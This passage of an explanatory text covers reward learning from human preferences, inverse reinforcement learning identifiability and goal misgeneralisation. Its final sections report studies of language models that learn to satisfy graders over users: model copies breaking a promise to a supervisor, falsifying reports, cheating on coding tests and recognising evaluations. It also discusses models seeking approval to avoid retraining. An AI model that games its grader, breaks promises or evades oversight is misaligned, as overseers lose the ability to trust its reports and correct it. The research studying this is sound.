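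One person in PRISM rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a standard greeting, three times and gave it scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They judged that 25 reflected no preference and 14 reflected a preference made up on the spot, such as a view on whether a neutral answer about a celebrity was balanced or evasive. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the ratings of two prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points in 17% of pairs.

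These inconsistencies don't average out. The more consistent half of PluriHarms raters scored prompts about 13 points more harmful than the other half, and removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale may explain some of this, because someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

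One objection is that an annotator who picks the same answer in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, which the Bradley-Terry model can represent. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for preferences that people construct from considerations that matter to them. It doesn't cover choices that depend on wording or on which answer came first, because those can change whenever the developer changes the questionnaire. A person's temporary state can have a similar effect. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), such states act like extra noise if they are independent across raters and over time and centred on a stable preference. Otherwise, the reward model learns a mixture that depends on the raters' states at the time.

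For transfer, the important question is whether disagreement reflects lasting differences between people. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous choices between two answers can't show this. They define persistent disagreement, τ, as the variance between people in their average choice, with the two answers coded as 1 and −1. Three quite different situations produce the same even split:

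| What lies behind a 50/50 split | Same person disagrees with themselves when asked twice | People who abstain if allowed | Could a new mix of the same kinds of people change the split? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers between the answers | 50% | None | No |
| Half always prefer one answer, half the other | 0% | None | Yes |
| Nobody has a preference and everyone guesses | 50% | All | No |

In all three situations, two different people disagree half the time. Asking the same people twice identifies the second situation, because the rate at which different people disagree, minus the rate at which people disagree with themselves, equals τ/2. Letting people abstain identifies the third. A developer therefore needs to do both, though a small subset of annotators may be enough. Reweighting by purpose is worthwhile only where the repeated questions show lasting disagreement between people.

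One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Repeated questions won't reveal this difference if each annotator applies their own meaning consistently, but their choices will measure different things under the same name. If the target population understands "helpful" differently from the annotators, S points at the choice, even if everyone would agree on which answer is more informative and which is more supportive.

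### How well can anyone know the latent features?

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's conditions require a set of features that includes everything that affects the reward and excludes anything merely correlated with it. The two researchers accept that nobody can list all these features and label every text for them, so in practice the model has to learn the features itself. It may then learn to reward length or formatting because they were correlated with good answers in the training data.

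Adding features to complete the list also makes overlap harder to achieve. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 kinds of answer and about a million kinds of ordered pair, before we count kinds of prompt or purposes. The Arena dataset that Driss and colleagues used has about 156,000 choices. Developers need far fewer combinations if they assume that the features' effects add up, but that assumption can fail, as in the example of concise summaries and longer stories.

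The pipeline in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) fits a small number of shared reward functions, then describes each annotator by the weight they give each one. If new users care about the same things in different proportions, a developer only has to estimate their weights. However, *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) points out that research on learned components has left open what they represent. A developer who doesn't know what the shared functions measure will struggle to tell whether a new population cares about something those functions don't cover.

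Asking people why they made a choice gives more direct information. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) added stated reasons such as "avoids collisions" to choices between examples of an agent's behaviour. When misleading correlations changed, their reward model was up to 1.5 times as accurate as the comparison models. Anyone can check reasons like these against the behaviour. Reasons for preferring one answer to a political or emotional question may be less reliable, since Ghafouri and colleagues' evidence suggests that people sometimes form the preference only when asked.

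Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend that developers change how they collect choices. A developer could generate two answers that differ in one feature, such as length, and see which one people prefer. This tests the features someone has thought of, but it requires an AI system that can change one feature without changing the others.

Breaking the link between purpose and prompt is easier, because it doesn't require knowing the features of the text. The developer can ask people to judge answers to prompts that someone else wrote, and record what each person wants from the system. In the second experiment, a training set with 10% mismatched prompts produced about half of the adversarial model's total improvement. To find out whether people with the same purpose judge alike in a new population, the developer also has to collect choices there, ideally on some of the same prompts and answers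 that the source users judged.

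## Rewards inferred from behaviour and moved to a new environment

A reward model learns from people's choices between answers. An observer can also infer a reward by watching an agent act, for instance to train a robot on a task someone has demonstrated. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning because it reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward and looks for behaviour that earns as much of it as possible.

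The main reason to infer a reward is to use it in a new environment. A robot that only copies a person's movements may fail when someone rearranges the room, but a robot that has learned what the person was trying to achieve can work out new movements. Economists make a similar argument, known as the Lucas critique. People change their decision rules when a government changes its policy, so forecasters need to know what people want as well as how they have behaved. But many rewards can explain the same behaviour, and they can lead to different behaviour in a new environment.

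### Many rewards for one policy

An environment has states s and actions a. Its transition probabilities give the chance of each next state s′ after the agent takes action a in state s. The agent receives a reward r(s,a) at each step and discounts future rewards by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. The agent's policy π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s.

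An agent that always takes the best action reveals little about its reward. Most identification results therefore assume an entropy-regularised agent, which gets a bonus for varying its behaviour. It takes better actions more often, but takes every action sometimes, and a larger bonus weight λ makes it more random. If V(s) is the total value the agent expects from state s onwards, its policy satisfies

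λ log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)|s,a] − V(s).

An observer who knew V could rearrange this to find the reward. But V depends on the reward, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that any function v of the state can take its place:

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)|s,a].

Every choice of v gives a reward for which the observed policy is best. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find, but the policy determines only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. That leaves n free values. One of them only adds a constant to every reward, which never changes behaviour, but the others can change behaviour in a new environment. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to more general state and action spaces, including continuous ones.

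Suppose a busker plays each day in either the park or the market, and each evening takes a tram or a bus to the next day's spot. The tram always goes to the park and the bus to the market, wherever he starts. He takes the tram 80% of the time from either place. Let λ = 1 and γ = 0.5.

If v is the same for both places, the formula implies that he values a tram ride 1.39 more than a bus ride and doesn't care where he plays. If v is 2.77 higher for the park, it implies that he values a day there 2.77 more than a day at the market and doesn't care how he travels. That difference tomorrow is worth 0.5 × 2.77 = 1.39 this evening, so he takes the tram as often as in the first case. Now suppose the city swaps the two routes.

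| Share of trips by tram | He likes trams | He likes the park |
|---|---|---|
| Original routes | 80% | 80% |
| Routes swapped | 80% | 20% |
| Original routes, but γ = 0.25 | 80% | 67% |

Mixtures of the two also fit. If a tram ride is worth 0.69 and a park day 1.39, he takes the tram 80% of the time on the original routes and 50% after the swap. Other values of v, including some that make him dislike trams or the park, can put the prediction for after the swap anywhere between 0 and 100%. Even a million recorded trips on the original routes would not narrow that range.

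### What a second environment adds

After the swap, a few weeks of trips would show which reward is right. Cao and colleagues proved that behaviour in two environments determines the reward up to a constant if the transitions or discount factors differ enough. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this condition into one that is easy to check. They write the formula for r once for each environment and subtract. The unknown reward cancels, leaving one linear equation for each state and action, with v₁(s) and v₂(s), the agent's values in the two environments, as the unknowns. With n states there are 2n unknowns. The observer can determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the matrix of coefficients

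[ I − γ₁T₁(a)  I − γ₂T₂(a) ], stacked over all actions a,

has rank 2n − 1, where T₁(a) and T₂(a) are the tables of transition probabilities for action a. The one missing rank is the harmless constant.

The busker has two states, so the rank must be 3. Observing him twice on the original routes gives a rank of 2, and observing him before and after the swap gives 3. Changing only his discount factor also gives 3, because a less patient busker puts less weight on tomorrow's pitch but the same weight on tonight's ride. The condition fails whenever two different choices of v, one for each environment, change the reward in exactly the same way, as *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains.

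Similarly, the lender in the debt-mark example could not separate the fork from the chain with more files from the same market. Outcomes from the new market would have helped, but mainly with predictions for that market. Behaviour in a second environment can do more because it determines the reward, so an observer who knows the routes in a third city can predict the busker's trips there without having watched him there. This depends on the strong assumption that the agent wants the same things everywhere and pursues them in the same way. In the selection diagram reward → behaviour ← transitions, this means that the selection node may point only at the transitions.

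An observer can't learn some rewards, no matter how many environments they try. If the busker enjoys sunny days, his trips can't reveal it, because he can't affect the weather. Rolland and colleagues prove that an observer can't identify the full reward from any number of agents when some part of the state changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. The inferred reward can still transfer to a new environment, since the busker's love of sunshine won't affect his trips in another city either. Rolland and colleagues also show that rewards learned in two environments lead to optimal behaviour in a third exactly when watching an agent in the third would not narrow the possible rewards any further.

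One test of this used a grid where a random wind pushes the agent around. The reward was never identifiable, but four agents facing different wind patterns were enough to train an optimal agent for other patterns. Another test modelled a firm choosing how much to invest while its productivity varied at random. The rank was 552, below the 799 needed to identify the reward, yet the learned reward still gave the right behaviour in a third environment with different productivity shocks.

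### Restricting the reward

An observer with data from one environment can sometimes identify the reward by assuming more about it. In the investment model, Rolland and colleagues could identify the reward exactly by assuming that it was a weighted sum of output, remaining capital and investment.

A common restriction is that the reward depends only on the state. Under this restriction, a liking for the park can explain the busker's choices, but a liking for trams cannot. Cao and colleagues give the exact condition under which such a reward is identifiable and show that some policies fit no state-only reward. If the busker took the tram 80% of the time from the park but 60% from the market, the observer could reject the restriction. Taking it 80% of the time from both places is consistent with a state-only reward, so an observer could wrongly adopt the restriction and predict 20% after the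 swap when the true figure is 80%.

Some methods choose a reward without making the choice obvious. Cao and colleagues point out that many inverse reinforcement learning methods in effect treat v as constant, as if the agent did not look ahead. An observer using such a method would conclude that the busker likes trams. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) describes another common choice, which is to fix the reward of one "anchor" action in every state. If the observer sets the reward for taking the bus to zero in both places, they will again conclude that the busker likes trams. The anchor does not affect predictions for the original routes, but it can completely determine the prediction for the new ones.

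### Which uses tolerate the ambiguity

Someone who wants another busker to play on the original routes can use either reward, because both produce the same behaviour there. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) say that a use of a reward tolerates the ambiguity in a kind of data if all rewards that fit the data give the same result in that use. They show that training an optimal agent in the original environment tolerates the ambiguity of most kinds of data, including demonstrations by an entropy-regularised agent. Error-free comparisons between stretches of behaviour are an exception, because they reveal only the order of the rewards and not their sizes.

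Ambiguity in the reward matters much more when the reward is moved to a new environment, especially if the reward can also depend on which state comes next. Suppose an action leads to state A or B with equal probability. Rewards of 1 and 1, 2 and 0, or 100 and −98 all average 1, so the agent's behaviour can't distinguish them. If the probability of A rises to 90%, the averages become 1, 1.8 and 80.2. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the transitions have changed, any expected reward in the new environment can be produced by some reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly. The result doesn't apply to rewards that depend only on the state and action, for which a second environment can resolve the ambiguity.

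### Transfer with limited data

The rank condition assumes that the observer knows each policy exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that a pair of environments can satisfy the condition and still be almost useless in practice. In the paper's example, the agent's actions have no effect in one environment and a tiny effect in the other. The agent's true reward is higher in one of two states, but the agent has so little control that the opposite reward explains its behaviour nearly as well. In a third environment, where actions matter, an agent trained on the opposite reward tends to leave the state with the higher true reward.

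The same can happen with the busker. Suppose that in a second city the tram and the bus each go to the wrong place on 1% of trips. A busker who likes trams still takes the tram 80% of the time, and one who likes the park takes it 79.6% of the time. The rank is 3, but the observer would need roughly 30,000 trips to tell these two buskers apart.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure how different two environments are by an angle θ. For each environment, they take the set of reward changes that leave behaviour there unchanged, and θ measures how far apart the two sets point. If the behaviour in both environments is within ε̂ of optimal for the learned reward, the loss in any new environment is at most

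ε̂ / [ησ sin²(θ/2)],

where η and σ depend on the agent's regularisation and the range of possible rewards. Halving a small angle roughly quadruples the bound. The bound is often very loose, because for entropy-regularised agents it grows exponentially with how far ahead the agent looks. They also prove that a reward learned in a single environment transfers approximately to environments that are similar enough to it.

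An observer who can choose where to watch can learn much more from some environments than from others. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method that picks the environment expected to reveal most about the parts of the reward that remain uncertain. They split the loss in a new environment into two parts. The first shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The second depends on aspects of the reward that cannot be learned from any of the available environments, so more demonstrations in those environments cannot reduce it.

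They tested this in randomly generated environments with 20 states. After 100 demonstrations from a set of ten environments, they measured the worst loss over 1,000 new environments. The table gives these losses multiplied by 100.

| Method | Ten environments about equally different from one another | Some much more different than others |
|---|---|---|
| Learn a reward, choosing environments | 2.86 | 12.63 |
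| Learn a reward, using each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Learn a reward from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copy behaviour from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

A reward learned from one environment transferred worse than copying the behaviour did, so inferring a reward is not always the better approach for a new environment. In a separate test with 100 mazes, a method that chose which mazes to use did as well with 20 demonstrations as using the mazes in turn did with 100. The method often chose mazes where the agent could not reach any goal. The agent wandered at random in those mazes, which showed that it was indifferent between all the places it could reach.

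Better estimation also helps when demonstrations are scarce. Hao and colleagues used a simulator of sepsis treatment, with 2,500 demonstration episodes from the source and 25,000 target episodes that recorded what happened but not the rewards. The usual approach estimates the reward first and then uses it to find a policy for the target. Estimating both together reduced the mean squared error in the value of target states from 83.4 to 6.7, but the policy's loss fell only slightly, from 0.171 to 0.168. Both approaches used "no treatment" as the anchor, so the comparison doesn't show whether that was the right choice.

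### When the agent is not optimal

Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that people don't behave like entropy-regularised agents. Their results also hold for agents with other mathematical rewards for variety, but the researchers leave open whether any of these describes real people better. Small departures from the assumed model cause limited error. Villin and colleagues' guarantees still hold with an added error proportional to how far the agent falls short of optimal, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour have a similar result.

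A change in how the agent makes decisions can do more harm. Suppose the busker likes the park but keeps taking the tram out of habit after the routes change. The observer sees 80% tram trips in both environments and concludes that he likes trams. Once he learns the new routes, his tram trips fall to 20%. Or suppose he does like trams, and the change makes him choose more carefully, lowering λ from 1 to 0.5. He then takes the tram 94% of the time, and an observer who still assumes λ = 1 concludes that he dislikes the park. In both cases the selection node points at behaviour as well as at the transitions, and the observer draws a confident but wrong conclusion from the second environment.

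The observer can sometimes detect this, because there may be no single reward that fits the behaviour in both environments. If one reward explains the busker's choices, the difference between his log-odds of taking the tram from the park and from the market should be the same before and after the swap. But the habit and the extra care would both pass this test, because he treats the two places alike throughout. The observer could wait until the busker has had time to learn the new routes, or test the predictions in a third city.

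### When the rewards are recorded

An analyst who has records of rewards doesn't need to infer them from behaviour, so the agent's mistakes matter less. Offline reinforcement learning uses records of states, actions and rewards to find a good policy without further experiments. As with risk scores, the target may differ from the source, and an unrecorded factor may have affected both the actions and the results.

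Deng, Kyrki and Baumann (2025), in *Transfer Learning in Latent Contextual Bandits with Covariate Shift Through Causal Transportability*, study a simple one-step version in which the best action depends on a context z, such as the weather, but the agent sees only a proxy w, such as a camera image. The source data record both. If only the frequency of each context changes, the transport formula for the reward y of an action x is

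P*(y|w, do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|z, x) P*(z|w).

Suppose roads are icy on 10% of summer days and 50% of winter days, and a camera flags 80% of icy roads and 10% of dry ones. A flagged road is icy 47% of the time in summer and 89% in winter. Suppose also that driving fast earns 10 on a dry road and loses 10 on an icy one, while driving slowly earns nothing. On flagged roads, driving fast is then slightly better in summer, and driving slowly is much better in winter. A car trained in summer can correct for the seasonal difference without seeing the ice. In winter the camera flags 45% of roads, so (45 − 10)/(80 − 10) = 50% are icy. The lender in the debt-mark example could work out the share of people under strain in the same way. In Deng and colleagues' simulations, agents that reused the source results without this correction did worse in the long run than agents that started from nothing.

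*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) extends this to decisions over many steps and to source data with hidden common causes. For example, unrecorded road conditions may cause both braking and accidents, so braking can look dangerous in the data. Liao and colleagues use a selection diagram to find which mechanisms each source shares with the target, then combine several sources to identify the target's rewards and transitions. They correct for the hidden causes with other recorded variables, such as proxies for those causes or variables that affect the result only through the action.

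Because the estimates are uncertain, they choose the policy with the best worst-case value among all the models that fit the data. In the one-step case with simple linear models, the loss compared with the best policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of records. The worst-case rule discourages actions that the records rarely contain, because their estimated values are the least certain. The rule doesn't protect against an error in the selection diagram. If a mechanism that the diagram treats as shared differs in the target, the true model may not be among those considered.

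## Trained agents that pursue the wrong goal in new situations

A developer who trains an agent by reinforcement learning knows the reward but may be wrong about which goal the agent has learned. If two goals earned the same reward throughout training, the agent could have learned either one, and the difference shows only when the situation changes. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its training rewarded.

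### The CoinRun experiment

CoinRun is a simple video game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The agent starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a single coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle kills it, and a level lasts at most 1,000 steps. Software generates the levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorising one route.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used the game to find out what a successful agent had learned. They trained neural networks that saw only the screen, and the only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In every training level the coin lay next to the wall at the right-hand end, and the agents learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end, generally ignoring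 the coin. Repeated training runs gave the same result.

An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident. A follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps and then moved the coin. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent used to measure how often this happens by accident. The small difference may reflect only the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, because it ran past coins without seeking them out.

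The coin was at the right-hand end of every training level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" always earned the same reward, and more levels of the same kind could not have separated them. This is a lack of overlap, which also occurs in preference data when two features of an answer always go together. In a selection diagram, the reward depends on where the agent is and where the coin is, and the selection node S points at the coin's position. Touching the coin earns 10 points in both populations of levels, but reaching the end earns 10 points only if the coin is there. Someone who knew the diagram would therefore know which goal carries over, but this can't be learned from the training data alone.

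Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels (2,000 in a set of 100,000), and a larger share helped more. An agent that ignored the coin would lose very little reward during this training. If it still hit 55.5% of the misplaced coins, it would miss the coin in less than 1% of all training levels. That small difference was evidently enough to change what the agent learned.

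Moving the coin a short way during training can also be enough. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level later found coins throughout the level. Langosco and colleagues had less success in a maze, where a mouse learned to find cheese in the upper right corner. When they varied the cheese's position within a larger region around the corner, the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large, probably because heading for the corner still brought it close to the cheese most of the time.

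Each new test rules out only some of the possible goals. Moving the coin showed that the CoinRun agent wasn't seeking coins, but it could have been either running right or heading for a tall wall. Further experiments favoured running right. The part of the network that chose actions and the part that estimated future reward had also learned different stand-ins for the coin. "The agent's goal" is therefore a summary of its behaviour, and a network need not contain a single goal. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition is likewise based on behaviour. It requires that the agent receive low reward in the new situation and that its movements be more probable for an agent pursuing some reward than for an aimless one.

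### What past behaviour can reveal

Developers can't always test an agent in a new situation beforehand. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much an observer can predict about the agent's choices there from its past behaviour. The paper assumes that the agent chooses the action with the best expected result according to an internal causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of every action in the training environment. The observer sees the circumstances, actions and results, but not the model. If one action has a better expected result than another under every causal model that fits these records, the observer can rule out the worse action.

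One example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Recovery also depends on blood pressure. In training, 40% of patients have blood pressure at a certain level. The AI then has to treat patients who all take a second drug that sets their blood pressure to that level.

| Per 100 patients | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| At that blood pressure, recover | 40 | 20 |
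| At that blood pressure, don't recover | 0 | 20 |
| At another blood pressure | 60 | 60 |
| Possible recoveries if everyone takes the second drug | 40 to 100 | 20 to 80 |

The second drug changes nothing for the 40 patients who were already at that level. The records can't show how the other 60 would do once their blood pressure changed, so anywhere from none to all of them might recover. For a treatment d and blood pressure z, with Y = 1 for recovery, this gives

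P_d(z, Y=1) ≤ P(Y=1|do(z, d)) ≤ P_d(z, Y=1) + 1 − P_d(z).

A could therefore be as much as 40 points worse than B (40 − 80), or as much as 80 points better (100 − 20). Bellot and colleagues write out two complete causal models that fit every record. In the first model, A cures 80% of patients on the second drug and B cures 20%. In the second model, A cures 40% and B cures 80%. An observer can't tell which model the AI has learned, and so can't predict which treatment it will choose.

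The range narrows if the new situation was common in training. In the table, A cures everyone at the relevant blood pressure and B cures half. If 90% of training patients already had that blood pressure, A would cure at least 90% of patients on the second drug and B at most 55%, so the observer could rule out B. With these success rates, this works whenever more than two-thirds of training patients had that blood pressure. In the CoinRun experiment, no training levels had the coin elsewhere, so the formula gives a range from 0 to 100%.

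These bounds assume that the agent pursues the recorded result. Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that pursues its own measure of recovery, which agrees with the recorded one in at least 90% of cases where the record shows recovery. By the AI's measure, A then succeeds for at least 36% of patients on the second drug, while B might succeed for all of them. A could be 64 points worse than B, rather than 40. If nothing connects the two measures, the observer can't rule anything out. Even perfect agreement in training doesn't help if training never included the new situation, which was the problem with the coin.

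If the AI learns that blood pressure will work differently but the observer doesn't know how, the observer can't rule out any action from records of the AI's past behaviour. Once the observer knows the change, records from several environments help, because the observer can use whichever gives the tightest limit. Allowing for errors in the AI's internal model widens the range. In one calculation, allowing a modest error raised the most by which A could be worse from 40 to 55 points.

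Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent able to adapt to a large enough range of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment. The medical example shows why. Without the second drug, 60% of patients recover under A and 40% under B. If the second model is true and a random share q of patients takes the second drug, recovery is (60 − 20q)% under A and (40 + 40q)% under B, so B becomes the better choice once q passes one-third. If the first model is true, A is always better. An agent that chooses correctly at every q must therefore behave differently in the two cases, although the original records are identical. An observer who sees the agent switch at one-third can also calculate that B would be 40 percentage points better if everyone took the second drug.

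This theorem concerns what an agent has learned about its environment, so it doesn't guarantee that the agent pursues the intended goal. An agent with a perfect model of CoinRun might still use that model to reach the right-hand end of the level rather than the coin.

### The user or the grader

Language models also get rewards during training, often from an automated grader that scores their answers. A model can learn to do what its users and developers intend, or it can learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking. Both tendencies produce the same answers whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended, so ordinary tests can't tell them apart.

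The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, studied saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training, so the results don't describe the publicly released o3. In one example, a copy from late in the run answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number but a stray block of data described a grader that rewarded even ones.

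Putting the grader's preference in the prompt is a poor test, because the model may doubt it or recognise a test. Højmark and colleagues instead changed what the model had learned. They wrote articles, textbooks and other documents as though a chosen claim were true, and trained the model further on them. One copy learned that its grader rewards one style of code and that users prefer another. A second copy learned the reverse. The team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the grader gap for a style f as

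rate of f when the grader likes f and users don't − rate of f when users like f and the grader doesn't.

If the first copy uses the style 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. Two copies are necessary because a single one might adopt a style because the documents mention it, or because it infers that users like whatever the grader likes. Reversing the preferences puts the grader and the users in conflict, just as moving the coin in CoinRun separated reaching the coin from reaching the end of the level.

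Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew between early and late training. When the researchers set users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU regulation against one another, the gaps stayed small and changed comparatively little. Training therefore made the model more responsive to the grader in particular.

Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then couldn't finish its task without it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise. Each number in the table is based on about 300 trials.

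| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing, leadership prefers honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership prefers finishing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gaps are more informative than the rates. Both sets of documents made the early copy break its promise much less often, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. The late copy's low rate of broken promises depended on what it had learned about the grader, so the 9% rate is weak evidence that it would keep a promise when nobody was grading. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

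To check that the method measures what it should, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority each time. They also tested models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. The average gap rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, but much less for Kimi K2.5, which had learned the cheating less strongly.

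Newer models show signs of similar behaviour. Early in training, copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader checks and adjusted their answers to suit it. But reasoning about a grader doesn't prove that a model would favour the grader over its users. The contrastive method can also fail if a model recognises the test. In one case, Højmark and colleagues saw GPT-5.5 treat a conflict between grader and user as a test and submit the code the user preferred.

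*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after reinforcement learning. The trend did not appear. Both results can be right, since Olmo's training may differ from o3's in length or in the tasks it used. For now, the evidence for growth during training comes mainly from a single run of one company's model.

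Even a large gap doesn't show why a model follows its grader. The model might value approval for its own sake, or seek it to avoid being retrained and so keep some other goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks. These motivations could produce the same gap while graders are present but quite different behaviour once graders are gone.

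### Why varied training may not be enough

The CoinRun result suggests varying the training until only the intended goal fits the rewarded behaviour. This works when developers can create situations in which the goals conflict, which was easy in CoinRun because they could move the coin. They cannot penalise reward-seeking itself this way, because they would need cases in which the grader approves but the model gets no reward, and the grader's approval is the reward. Developers can improve the grader so that it rewards the intended behaviour more often, but a reward-seeker that correctly predicts the better grader will still get full reward. If it predicts wrongly and loses reward, further training may teach it to predict better.

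Varied training may even favour reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* supports this with a toy model in which enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate by the end of training, however unlikely it was at the start.

Suppose a developer trains an agent for 1,000 rounds. If every round uses the same kind of task, a trick that works only on that kind can help in all 1,000 rounds, and so can a habit of working out what the grader rewards. If the developer spreads the rounds evenly over 100 kinds of task, each trick can help in only 10 rounds, while the habit can still help in all 1,000.

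This argument applies to any strategy that works everywhere, including careful reasoning and trying to do what the user asked. Varied tasks alone therefore don't determine whether an agent learns to serve the user or the grader. Grading mistakes can favor serving the grader, because a reward-seeking agent earns more on every task where the grader rewards something the user didn't want. Adding many new tasks with hastily written graders could therefore do more harm than adding a few with careful ones.

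Researchers have not yet shown how strong this effect is in large models. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to measure the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, which could help researchers find out. The o3 study followed one run over time and didn't compare narrow training with varied training. A direct test would train two copies of a model with the same amount of computing, one on a few kinds of task and one on many, and then measure the grader gap in each. Developers still have good reason to vary features such as the coin's position when they know which goals they are trying to separate. But until someone runs this test, they can't take a wide range of training tasks as evidence that the model has learned the intended goal.

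### A network's own tendencies

One could object that the comparison between risk scores and learned objectives leaves out how training selects a goal. Identifiability concerns what the data and stated assumptions determine, but training produces a single network, which will behave in some definite way in each new situation. The CoinRun agents kept learning to run right although another goal fitted the data equally well, so something in the networks or the training method must have favoured running right. If such tendencies, called inductive biases, are regular enough, a developer could predict the learned goal without data that distinguish the candidate goals. Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralisation depends mostly on these biases.

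As the objection says, data alone don't settle what an agent will do, but the same is true of an ordinary risk score. A logistic regression gives a definite prediction for a voucher holder even if its training data included none, because it assumes that the features' effects add up in the same way for everyone. That prediction can still be wrong. A network's tendencies play the same role as the assumptions in a causal diagram, and the theory of identification shows where a prediction depends on them. If a developer knows the tendencies, adding them to the assumptions may make the learned goal identifiable. Without that knowledge, the developer has no grounds for expecting the network to learn the intended goal rather than another that fits the training data equally well.

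*Training for Alignment* (Gao and Wolitzky, 2026) presents an economic model in which a trainer corrects an agent's behaviour in some situations, hoping that its underlying bias will change in others too. How much the bias changes depends partly on what it was at the start, and the best training deliberately overcorrects. But this generalisation is valuable only if the trainer knows something about how biases in different situations are related. If the bias could take any form at all, correcting it in one situation gives the trainer nothing to rely on in another.

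Some evidence on these tendencies comes from small games. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training data favoured neither colour nor shape, so the preference must have come from the network, the training method or how the objects looked on screen. If the developer had wanted the agent to seek lines, it would have pursued the wrong goal in most trials. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied these tendencies across over 100 sequences of training tasks and more than 250 new environments, and found that salient features drive how agents generalise.

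The habits a language model has before reinforcement learning can influence which habits training strengthens. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows this in a small simulated model, where traits became more common if they went with high reward and rarer if they went with low reward. Suppose half of a model's correct answers restate the question, but only a tenth of its wrong ones do. If training raises the share of correct answers from 50% to 90%, the share of all answers that restate the question rises from 30% to 46%, even if restating it never helped. A trait absent at the start could not spread in the simulation, even if it would have gone with high reward.

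The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a similar idea to predict how a full-sized language model will change. Its developers measured how common each behaviour was before reinforcement learning, when the model had only imitated examples. They then combined this with the behaviour's advantage under the reward. If π is the share of answers with the behaviour, g its advantage in reward and L its log-odds, then

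dL/dt ≈ 2κηg π(1 − π),

where κη is a constant of the training method. For the same advantage, the log-odds of a behaviour found in half of all answers change about 25 times as fast as those of one found in 1%. The developers found that starting behaviour was a useful guide, though some behaviours became much more or less common during training, and that including the advantage improved their predictions.

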